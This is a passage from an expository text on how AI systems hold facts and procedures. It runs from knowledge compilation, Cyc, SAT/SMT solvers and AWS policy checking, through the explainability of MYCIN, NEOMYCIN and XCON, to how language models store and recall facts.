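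They called the sudden change a "computational cliff" and warned designers not to trust their intuitions about where it lies. The test stays easy with two other additions that looked at least as dangerous: requiring a minimum number of fillers, and chaining slots together. Combined, these additions let a user describe "a person with at least two grandchildren".

The difficulty of reasoning comes from the distinctions a language can express, whatever its notation. Hand-written code that correctly answered every question posed in the language would have the same worst cases as an inference engine. Procedures are faster when they answer fewer questions or when someone has done part of the work in advance.

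### Paying in advance

Knowledge compilation takes the second route. Suppose a boiler has two rules:

- The valve is open or the alarm sounds.
- If the valve is open, the light is on.

A compiler could turn the rules "if the valve is open, the light is on" and "if the valve is shut, the alarm sounds" into one statement: either the valve is open and the light is on, or the valve is shut and the alarm sounds. To find out whether the light or the alarm must be on, the machine tests the case where both are off. That case contradicts both alternatives, so the answer is yes. With the original rules, the machine would have had to combine the two rules using the fact that the valve is either open or shut.

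The compiled statement is in decomposable negation normal form (DNNF). *Compiling Possibilistic Networks* (2012) explains that in this form, the parts joined by "and" never share a variable. For example, "the valve is open" and "the light is on" use different variables, so the machine can check each part separately, and a choice it makes for one can't affect the other.

Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compared many such forms by how compact they are and by which questions and changes they handle in polynomial time, meaning that the time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the compiled form. At a minimum, they required a fast way to test whether a given clause follows, such as "the light is on or the alarm sounds". *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) examines a form that meets this requirement but has no known fast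 way to incorporate a newly learned value, such as "the valve is shut". The paper concludes that the form is therefore not a good target for compilation.

The time that compiling saves is easy to estimate. Suppose it takes an hour, and cuts the time for a query from 2 seconds to 2 milliseconds. Each query then saves 1.998 seconds, so the number of queries needed to recover the hour is

3,600 ÷ 1.998 ≈ 1,802.

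This assumes that the statements stay the same. Some changes take little work. For example, if the machine learns that the boiler's valve is shut, it can cross out the first alternative. But if an engineer adds the rule "if the alarm sounds, the pump stops", the machine may have to compile everything again, because the alarm already appears in the compiled statement and joining the new rule to it with "and" would break the ban on shared variables. If that happens daily and users ask 1,000 questions a day, the machine spends 60 minutes compiling to save 33. With 10,000 questions a day, the same 60 minutes of compiling saves about five and a half hours.

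Total time isn't always the right measure, since a hospital might gladly run a computer all night so that doctors get instant answers in the morning. A more serious problem is that somebody may correct a statement and forget to recompile. The machine then keeps answering from the old version, while anyone who reads the statements sees the new one.

The one-hour estimate is also too low for some sets of statements, because the compiled form can be exponentially larger than the original. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that, in practice, programs that work directly on the original problem can be faster than those that compile it first.

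### Rules learned from practice

A system can also compile its knowledge as it works. The psychologist John Anderson made this central to ACT, a theory of human thinking that researchers now run as a computer program, ACT-R. The program has separate memories for facts and production rules. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026), one example of a fact is "apple is a kind of fruit", and one example of a rule is to click the submit button once an answer is ready. According to ACT, beginners rely on general rules that look up facts at every step, and practice gradually replaces these with specific rules that don't need the look-up.

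Take someone learning to open the doors in a new office, who starts with two rules and a fact:

- If the goal is to open a door, recall its code.
- If a code comes to mind, key it in.
- The code for the storeroom is 4719.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that ACT-R combines two rules that fire one after the other, and any fact retrieved between them, into a single rule. Here it would produce the rule "if the goal is to open the storeroom, key in 4719".

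The new rule is faster but has fewer uses. The program can also use the fact to answer "which door has the code 4719?", whereas the rule only works from the door to the code. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes the same asymmetry in Soar, another program of this kind. The rule also contains its own copy of the code, so if the office changes the code and someone corrects the fact, the rule will still key in 4719. ACT-R has some protection against bad rules because it must learn a rule several times before using it and tracks how useful each rule is. These safeguards make it slower to adopt a rule, but they don't update the rule when the fact changes.

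Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, learns more abruptly. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it reaches an impasse and sets up a smaller problem to resolve it. Once it has a result, a process called chunking traces the rules and facts that led there and combines them, however many steps there were, into a single rule that Soar can use at once. Learning this quickly suits a machine better than a theory of people. To match human learning closely, researchers had to modify Soar so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

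A common use of chunking is known as "speed-up learning" (*Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, 2021), but learned rules can also slow a system down. Steven Minton discovered this while working on PRODIGY, a planning program that solved a problem, explained why its choices had succeeded or failed, and turned the explanation into rules for making similar choices. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated that such rules help only if they save more time in total than the system spends testing whether they apply.

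If a planner has learned 500 rules and takes a millisecond to test each one, testing adds half a second to every decision. If one of the rules applies at every hundredth decision and saves ten seconds, the average saving is only a tenth of a second per decision. The planner is then slower than it was without the rules, even though every rule is correct and helps when it applies. Running the system longer may not help, because it must test the rules at every decision. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, therefore had the program estimate how much time its learned rules saved and how much time it spent testing them.

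### A circuit with no statements in it

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling took compilation further in the 1980s. They were interested in machines such as mobile robots and factory controllers, which Kaelbling's *Representation in Situated Agents* calls "situated" because they interact continuously with a changing environment. In their approach, the designer uses a logic of knowledge to describe what the machine should know and do. A compiler then turns the description into a digital circuit that contains no symbolic expressions and has a provable limit on its response time.

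Suppose a robot has a bumper on each side. The designer might write:

- If a bumper is pressed, there is an obstacle on that side.
- If there is an obstacle on either side, the path is blocked.
- If the path is blocked, the robot should stop.

A compiler can reduce this to one gate that cuts the motor when either bumper sends a signal. The circuit doesn't contain the sentence "the path is blocked" or search for a proof of it. The designer can still say that the robot knows the path is blocked, in the sense that the gate's output is on only when the path is blocked.

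This is a problem for Smith's hypothesis, which requires any intelligent process to contain ingredients that observers would read as propositions. Here the propositions are in the designer's files, not in the process itself. This case fits much better with Newell's distinction between what a system knows and how it stores that knowledge.

The drawback is that the running circuit can't accept any information its designer didn't provide for. McCarthy's Advice Taker could in principle have accepted the sentence "the left bumper is broken", but this robot needs a new circuit, and until it gets one, it may stop for obstacles that aren't there. An engineer who has only the circuit also can't tell which assumption failed. The approach makes most sense where response time is critical and the environment is predictable enough to describe in advance.

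### Cyc's readable layer

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is an attempt to write down common sense by hand, and it keeps knowledge as both statements and procedures while running. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, estimate that the project took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements, most of them general rules of thumb. Cyc began with frames and if-then rules, but by the late 1980s its builders had decided that these couldn't express enough and had moved to CycL, a language that goes beyond first-order logic and allows statements about other statements.

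That put Cyc at the end of Levesque and Brachman's tradeoff where reasoning takes the most computation. Its builders responded by separating the system's knowledge from the methods it uses to reason efficiently. People read and write each statement in CycL, but the system can also hold the same knowledge in several other forms, each with its own special-purpose reasoner. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations, for example, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc repeatedly uses the most efficient one that can make progress on the problem.

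Another reasoner handles relations such as "is located in". To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. Cyc computes all the indirect links in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step.

Storing every pair of places, rather than only the direct links, makes a system harder to maintain. In a chain of 12 places, each inside the next, there are 11 direct links but 66 pairs to store. If the link between the sixth and seventh places is wrong, 36 of the stored pairs depend on it. The builders change one statement, and the system then has to find and repair the rest.

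Cyc's team often wrote a new reasoner after finding that the system reached the right answers too slowly. They showed Cyc's step-by-step argument to people who knew the subject, asked how those experts avoided such long reasoning, and programmed the shortcut. Cyc's readable statements therefore helped the team write better procedures, and also let the system list every fact and rule behind an answer, with the source of each.

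Lenat admitted that the general theorem prover, which Cyc kept as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off about a decade before the paper appeared, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. This is strong evidence against relying on a single general prover for a language as rich as CycL. It also means Cyc's answers depend on which special reasoners it has, as well as on what its statements imply. Levesque and Brachman had objected to provers with time limits for the same reason.

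Outsiders have had little chance to check how well the combination works because Cyc is proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that this secrecy may be one reason its approach didn't spread.

### General solvers get faster

Meanwhile, general reasoning over simpler languages became much more practical. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes statements built from "and", "or" and "not", and looks for a way to make them all true. The worst cases are still as hard as ever, but solvers have become very good at many practical problems. Amazon published a comparison of the winners of the annual SAT competition from 2002 to 2021, all run on the same hardware and problems. Later winners could solve more problems in the same time, so the improvement came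 from better programs, not just faster chips.

Much of this progress comes from learning from failure. Suppose a solver makes a bad first choice, then sets twenty unrelated true-or-false items before it reaches the contradiction that choice caused. PLANNER's kind of backtracking returns to the most recent choice, so it may try all 2²⁰ settings of the unrelated items, about a million, and fail the same way each time. A modern solver traces the contradiction to the bad choice, adds a statement ruling it out, and goes straight back to change it. The added statement follows from the existing ones by resolution, which MIT had dismissed as hopelessly slow but which became useful again once programs could select which steps were worth taking.

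SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers add specialized modules to this general search. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how a solver divides the work when checking a program that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. The SAT solver splits the problem into cases. One module handles arithmetic and another works out which expressions must be equal, and each returns contradictions as new clauses. Unlike Cyc's reasoners, these modules all contribute to one search with a precise definition of a correct answer.

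The two main SMT solvers for checking programs, Z3 and cvc5, have about 519,000 and 358,000 lines of code, which makes them hard to understand. Program checkers trust solvers' answers, but researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Sundance, a smaller solver, has 13,612 lines because it supports only what program checkers need. Whenever it reports that a set of statements has no solution, it also produces a proof that another program can check. On 4,086 test problems that its developers hadn't used while building it, Sundance solved 86.7% within ten seconds, compared with 90.5% for cvc5 and 82.7% for Z3 when Z3 also had to produce proofs. With a minute per problem, it fell behind both, at 90.2% against 95.3% and 97.7%. For many users, being able to read the solver's code and check its answers may be worth solving fewer problems.

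### Checking who can get into a cloud account

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, uses solvers to check access policies, the rules that determine who can use a customer's data. Consider a policy for one file:

- Allow staff.
- Allow the auditors.
- Deny anyone on the guest network who isn't staff.

An auditor on the guest network can't open the file, although someone reading only the second line might think otherwise. Real policies can be much longer, and reading them line by line isn't enough to tell who can open a file.

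*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that translates policies into logic. To check that only staff and auditors can open the file, Zelkova asks a solver to find a request from somebody else that the policy allows. If the solver finds one, the customer has an example of the mistake. If it shows that there is none, the guarantee covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* (2026) reports that the services of the group behind Zelkova now handle billions of queries a day. One solver, cvc5, accounts for about a billion daily calls, according to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

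Zelkova's problem is even harder in the worst case than satisfiability, so these figures show how far worst-case results can be from everyday experience. The worst case still matters, though. Clark Barrett, whose group at Stanford develops cvc5, says that a change to a solver's code makes it do better 80% of the time and worse 20%. If a check that used to finish runs out of time after an upgrade, AWS may have to treat private data as public and block access to it, even though the customer changed nothing. AWS therefore runs several solvers on the same question and takes the first answer. When a new version of cvc5 proved slower on some queries, AWS added it and kept the old one.

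AWS uses a separate authorization engine, not a solver, to decide each request. By AWS's count, the engine handles over 1.2 billion requests a second. It always checks the same thing, whether the policies allow the request, so a direct procedure is the obvious choice.

As programmers improve the code, the procedure may stop matching the intended meaning of the policies. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* describes how AWS spent four years rebuilding its authorization engine in Dafny, a language that turns claims about a program into statements for a solver to check. The solver checks them before the program runs, so it doesn't delay requests. AWS introduced the new engine in 2024, and it was three times as fast as the old one.

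## Which form made expert systems easier to explain and maintain?

AWS's authorization engine has code that the machine runs and a separate specification that people check the code against. Most expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave advice in specialist fields such as medicine, had no separate specification. Their knowledge consisted largely of production rules, which the machine ran directly and experts could supposedly read and correct one at a time.

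The best-documented test of this promise is MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections and recommend antibiotics.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected the rules that could draw a conclusion about the organism and tried to establish their conditions by applying further rules or asking the doctor. It recorded this process in a history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry held a goal and the question or rules that MYCIN had tried for it. If a rule had failed, the entry also showed which condition was responsible.

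MYCIN could print any rule in English because its designers built all the rules from about 60 basic functions. Each function had an English template with blanks to fill in, so nobody had to write a separate description for a new rule.

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could reply WHY. The program took this to mean "which rule needs this information, and what goal does that rule serve?" Each further WHY moved one goal up the tree, much as SHRDLU moved up its stack. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a patient with meningitis. MYCIN's 23rd question was whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Three WHYs in a row produced three rules:

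1. If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is not immunosuppressed. (Rule 343)
2. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received corticosteroids. (Rule 395)
3. If the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria. (Rule 543)

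The number is a certainty factor, which would be 1 for a definite conclusion. From this replay, the doctor can see that a "no" rules out steroids, and with them one reason to suspect these bacteria. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids. MYCIN had not asked about them because it had already found the fourth condition of rule 543 to be false, and its reply gave this reason and traced it back through rule 395 to question 23.

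Doctors used HOW questions to move down the tree. In another consultation, a doctor asked how MYCIN had established that an organism could grow with or without oxygen, and it cited rule 027. When the doctor asked how it had obtained the result of a gram stain, a laboratory test for classifying bacteria, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN built its explanations from the rules it had actually used, which is a good reason to trust those explanations. But it couldn't read the code of its rule interpreter, so the designers put the necessary information about the interpreter into separate routines, one for each type of question. Anyone who changed the interpreter also had to update those routines.

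The replay of rule 543 also doesn't show why steroids should suggest *E. coli*. Clancey explains that steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. The 0.4 is also unclear, because certainty factors in rules of this kind reflected both the evidence for an organism and how important it was to consider that organism when choosing treatment. The doctor could mistake the number for a probability and can't tell how much each factor contributed to it.

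### What the order of the conditions hid

Clancey studied these gaps while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Students have to learn how to approach a case, so GUIDON needed to explain why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. Rule 535 shows why this was difficult. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
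3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If the rule's conditions all hold, there is some evidence for two kinds of bacteria. MYCIN checked the conditions from the top, as Prolog does, so their order determined what it investigated next. Because "meningitis" came above "bacterial", it identified the patient's infection before considering which type of meningitis it was. Rule 543 begins with the same three conditions. Together, such rules contained a diagnostic plan to start with broad categories of disease and work down to particular organisms. Nobody had written this plan down explicitly, so Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing a tree of MYCIN's goals and listing the order in which the program settled them.

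The rule checks the patient's age before it asks about alcoholism, so MYCIN never asks whether a small child is an alcoholic. If the age condition came last, the rule would support the same conclusions, but doctors would have to answer that question about five-year-olds. No rule states the assumption that children aren't alcoholics.

Other parts of the order were accidental. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids, for example, because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student watching the program couldn't tell this accidental order from the deliberate plan, and the replay didn't distinguish them either.

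In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls wondering whether stating the point about age as a separate rule would be any more explicit, since MYCIN didn't understand alcoholism in either case. A separate rule would still be useful. A doctor could find it and disagree with it, the program could apply it wherever alcoholism came up, and a certainty factor could allow for the occasional teenage alcoholic.

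### The missing medical reasons

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he was writing an essay about why one of its rules was so hard to understand: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He understood the words but not why the rule was correct. The rule is correct because the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when an infection threatens a child's life, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

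Knowing the reason for the rule also helps someone check it. Clancey's 1983 article gives the age as under 8, while his 1993 article gives it as under 7. Nobody can tell from the rule alone which is right, but someone who knows that the harm is to developing teeth can look up when teeth finish developing.

Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar gap in a rule that recommends carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another antibiotic. The rule doesn't record that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A maintainer who didn't know this might remove one of them as unnecessary.

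Rules without reasons can also fail when circumstances change. Clancey mentions cases of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who hadn't visited the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally pick up the organism. Unusual winds had carried it to them. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can explain these cases, but a program that only associates the disease with travel can't.

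Adding the reasons is hard. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no obvious stopping point, and a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. A program that reasoned through every causal step could also be worse at diagnosis. For example, doctors usually can't observe how bacteria entered the body, and often infer it from the diagnosis.

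Clancey therefore wanted to keep the rules and store the reasons for them alongside. He wrote a demonstration program that linked the conditions of 40 meningitis rules to the stages of an infection, from the bacteria's entry into the body to the symptoms. For rule 535, it explained that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection and may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs.

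### NEOMYCIN separates strategy from medicine

MYCIN's builders already had one way to write down strategy. Randall Davis, who had developed the explanation facility, had also introduced metarules, rules about the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule gave rules about Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, priority over rules about gram-positive rods. This metarule follows the principle of considering common causes first but doesn't state it. An infection with different common causes would need another metarule, which would also leave the principle unstated.

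Clancey and Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separates three kinds of content:

- **Strategy:** if there are unusual causes, pursue them. (This metarule comes after one for common causes.)
- **Classification:** the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis include gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*.
- **Diagnostic rules:** a low white blood cell count, for instance, is evidence for certain gram-negative rods.

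If doctors decide that *Listeria* is a common cause after all, they can change its classification without editing the strategy. A single edit to the strategy changes it for every disease. The program can also explain its questions in terms that a student can apply to other cases.

The reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. NEOMYCIN didn't make everything explicit. Some of its metarules were in an arbitrary order, and it still had no record of the medical reasons behind its diagnostic rules.

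Clancey later pointed out that being more explicit has drawbacks. "Ask general questions first" is simple advice. A program that specifies exactly when to follow it, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and a finding is rare, needs data on the doctor's time constraints and the rarity of each finding. It may also fail to follow the advice in other cases where it would have helped.

NEOMYCIN was an improvement because it separated facts from their use, as Hayes had proposed for logic programs. Clancey described its strategy as more like a procedure for conducting a long dialogue, so NEOMYCIN still had procedural knowledge, but in a form people could read.

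### XPLAIN keeps a record of how the program was written

William Swartout at MIT started from a different medical program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which adjusted patients' doses of the heart drug digitalis. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he argued that translating a program's code into English can describe what the program does but usually can't justify it. The programmer needs the justifying knowledge only while writing the program, and doesn't put it in the code. The usual alternative was to write explanations by hand and store them as text, but then somebody had to revise the text whenever the code changed.

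Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, presented a system that created consulting programs as well as explaining them. Suppose a program asks for the level of calcium in a patient's blood and lowers the dose of digitalis if the level is high. Replaying its code would reveal that much and no more. XPLAIN would start from facts and a general principle:

- High calcium can make the heart more likely to produce dangerous extra beats, and so can digitalis.
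- If a patient has a condition with the same dangerous effect as a drug, give less of the drug.

It would derive the instruction about calcium from these and record the derivation. If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, it could trace the instruction back to the fact and the principle. The same principle would produce an instruction about low potassium, which has a similar effect on the heart.

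This approach also makes maintenance easier. If doctors correct the principle, XPLAIN can regenerate the program, and its explanations will still match the code. But this only works if someone has stated the facts and principles and nobody edits the generated program by hand. XPLAIN can't justify the principles themselves, so a doctor who doubts one has to look elsewhere for evidence.

### Six thousand rules at Digital Equipment

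Medical knowledge changes more slowly than a computer manufacturer's catalogue. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a rule-based system called XCON, originally R1, to work out how the parts of a customer's order should fit together. A typical computer had about 90 components, including cabinets, cables and disk drives.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) calls maintenance the most serious drawback to emerge after DEC deployed the system in 1981.

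DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge in the system changed each year. Any program would have had to keep up with that, so the high rate of change isn't in itself evidence against rules. Wright also thought that rules had advantages over the conventional approaches DEC had tried earlier. The growing difficulty of each change is better evidence against rules, because independent rules should have been about as easy to edit in the seventh year as in the first.

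*OPS-5 Rules*, a teaching page named after the language of XCON's rules, gives an invented example that shows how they could depend on each other. In *OPS-5 Rules*, a rule applies if:

- the current goal is to assign a power supply to a cabinet
- the cabinet's current requirement is over 5 amps
- the cabinet has more than 7 units of free space.

It then does four things:

1. Add a power supply of a particular type.
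2. Delete the current goal.
3. Reduce the free space by 7 units.
4. Create a new goal, to deal with the power cord.

Four of these seven parts concern power supplies and space. The other three, the condition about the goal and the two actions that replace it, control what happens next. An engineer who wants the system to install a fan before it deals with the power cord has to change this rule and every other power-supply rule that creates the same goal. If the engineer misses one, some orders will skip the fan, even though each rule still looks reasonable when read separately.

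DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and began writing XCON's successor in it. RIME kept if-then rules but organised them around a common method, with distinct steps for proposing actions, rejecting unsuitable ones, choosing one and carrying it out. Developers could then see a rule's role from its place in the method instead of inferring it from the goals that the rule created and deleted. NEOMYCIN did something similar for diagnosis. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the successor was still under development, so their paper can't show how much easier maintenance became.

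In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann compared XCON with three other programs that did similar work and argued for an architecture different from that of conventional rule systems.

### Procedures that people can read

If a large part of an XCON rule describes what to do next, a designer might as well write the sequence as a procedure. Georgeff and Bonollo (1983) took this approach in *Procedural Expert Systems*, which described a way to represent experts' procedures explicitly, alongside declarative knowledge, and applied it to faults in car engines. They said it kept the modularity, explanations and ease of extension that people valued in expert systems. Clancey's findings suggest that ordinary rule-based systems had less of these qualities than that claim implies.

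At SRI, Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed the idea into the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). It had a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, and a library of procedures for achieving them. One application was handling faults in the space shuttle's Reaction Control System, the small thrusters that control which way the shuttle points. Astronauts already had written procedures for such faults, which made PRS a natural fit. A simplified, invented procedure might look like this:

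- **Use when:** the pressure in a fuel tank is falling.
- **Goal:** find out where the leak is.
- **Steps:** close the valve between the tank and the thrusters, then check the pressure again. If it is still falling, report a leak on the tank's side of the valve. Otherwise, report a leak on the other side.

In XCON's style, these steps might be spread over several rules linked by temporary goals, but here an engineer can read them in order. The format resembles a PLANNER theorem. Georgeff and Lansky (1986), in *Procedural Knowledge*, added a definition of what such procedures mean apart from how they run, the sort of definition Hayes had found missing from CONNIVER. The leak procedure can be read as a claim that completing the steps will locate the leak, or as instructions for locating it. Kowalski had found the same two readings in Horn clauses, but a sequence of actions is awkward to write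 as a Horn clause.

PRS also stored its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly while running. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) applied this to a mobile robot, which could therefore reason about its own intentions. The same information could help a person understand what the robot is doing and why.

Procedures that are easy to read individually can still conflict. Suppose another procedure needs to fire the thrusters while the valve is closed. Each procedure looks correct by itself, so an engineer would have to consider them together to notice the problem. The steps also leave out why closing the valve is safe. The evidence of XCON's difficulties comes from years of commercial use, and there is much less evidence that PRS-style procedures are easier to maintain.

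### Three meanings of "inspectable"

These systems differ in three properties that people tend to group together as "inspectable." A system's pieces are readable if a person can understand each rule or procedure on its own. Their interaction is predictable if a person can work out what they will do together and what else a change will affect. Its reasons are recorded if the system stores why each piece is correct or why someone included it.

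| System | Readable pieces | Predictable interaction | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Yes | Poor: order mattered, often without explanation | No: only which rules it used |
| NEOMYCIN | Yes | Better: most strategy was explicit | No medical reasons |
| XPLAIN | Yes, in English translation | Partly: the record linked each step to its purpose | Yes |
| R1/XCON | Mostly, for trained readers | Poor: rules passed control to each other | Not in the rules themselves |
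| PRS | Yes | Good within a procedure, weaker between procedures | Goals and intentions, but not why a procedure works |

Winograd's contrast between modularity and interaction helps explain why it wasn't enough for each piece to be readable. XCON's rules obscured the kind of sequence that PRS's procedures showed directly, even though rules were supposed to be more readable. A doctor deciding whether to trust a recommendation mostly needs the reasons, while an engineer changing a dozen rules a day mostly needs to predict how they will interact. This evidence suggests that the choice between rules and procedures matters less than recording the control flow and the reasons where people can find them.

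Clancey nevertheless thought that MYCIN's uniform rules had helped the project succeed, because they let people build and test the program quickly when little was known about expert systems. The rules also put the medical knowledge in a form he could study, which is how he discovered what was missing.

The recorded reasons for rules need maintenance too. By 1993 Clancey no longer saw them as objective proof that a rule was correct, since people could justify the same rule differently as circumstances changed. He wanted the record to include what had been wrong with the previous version when people used it. The next person to edit the rule could then avoid bringing back an old mistake.

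## How do neural networks hold facts and procedures?

MYCIN and XCON used rules that people wrote and could read. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next.

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. It gets its weights from a training program, which works roughly like this:

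1. Take a passage from a large collection of documents and turn each word into a list of numbers. (Real models split some words into smaller pieces, called tokens.)
2. Run these numbers through the network, which multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each word that could come next.
3. Look up the word that really came next, and change the weights slightly so that this word would have been more probable.
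4. Repeat this for billions or trillions of words.

To answer a question, a trained language model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked one model for the tallest mountain in the world, and it named Mount Everest and gave the height as 29,029 feet. When they asked it to calculate (7 − 4) × 7, it subtracted, then multiplied, and answered 21. The model can therefore state a fact and carry out a method, but it does both through the same multiplying and adding, and its weights contain neither a sentence about Everest nor a numbered list of steps for arithmetic.

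A neural network's weights fit neither side of the 1970s dispute. Nobody writes a weight as a sentence or an instruction, and a weight can't be true or false, although the model's answer can. A weight's effect depends on the text so far and on the other weights, and it may contribute to answers on many unrelated subjects. Smith's hypothesis doesn't fit well either, because no observer would naturally read a table of numbers as propositions, even though the weights cause the model's behaviour. Newell's knowledge level is easier to apply, as it was with the robot whose circuit contained no statements. We can say that the model knows Everest's height without finding where it stores the figure. However, the robot's designer worked from a file of propositions, and there is no such file for a language model.

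### Where a model stores a fact

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a later "she", while the MLP works on each position separately. Many researchers believe that the MLPs store most of a model's facts. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an MLP works like a key-value memory, in which a particular pattern (the key) triggers a particular contribution to the output (the value).

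To see how this could work, suppose a toy model represents the text so far with two numbers. The first is 2 if the text mentions Tokyo, the second is 1 if the text contains a question whose answer is a country, and each is otherwise 0. One unit in the MLP adds the two numbers, subtracts 2, and adds any positive result to the score for "Japan". If the question is which country Tokyo is in, the result is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and "Japan" becomes more likely. If the question is about a river in Tokyo, the result is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, and the unit adds nothing to the score. A real model uses thousands of numbers at each position, nobody labels them, and many units may contribute to one fact.

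A neural network can store a fact but have difficulty recalling it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four short questions without the passage. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two of the questions would ask for the club and two for the band.

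GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34%. Obscure facts were the hardest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular. Of those stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most popular pages and 63.3% from the least popular. Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needs one success in two attempts to count as storing a fact, but four in four to count as knowing it. The definitions don't explain why recall was so much lower for obscure facts.

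When the models wrote a chain of thought, the reasoning text before an answer, the share of facts they failed to recall dropped to 11–12%, even though none of the questions needed more than one step. Calderon and colleagues think the extra text mainly helps a model find what it has already stored, because it helped far less with facts the model hadn't stored. Similarly, a longer search might have helped Green's QA3 when it answered "no proof found".

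### Which documents teach facts and methods

The most direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing that for millions of documents would take too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with influence functions, a mathematical method that approximates how much the probability of an answer would have changed if training had given one document slightly more or less emphasis.

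They applied the method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million of the documents that both had trained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics. A document containing the answer appeared among the 500 most influential for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the 5 million documents contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps.

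The influential documents for the mathematics questions tended to show how to do the calculation. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), the slope is (8 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1), or 3. Documents that gave this method in code or as a formula were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions had no such connection.

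In the 1970s, people usually claimed that a statement has many uses and a procedure has one. Here, by contrast, documents about methods helped with many questions, while documents that stated a fact mostly helped with questions about that fact. The contrast isn't exact, because some of the influential documents were declarative. For example, a formula for the slope is a statement that can be true or false, but it gave the model an ability to calculate slopes.

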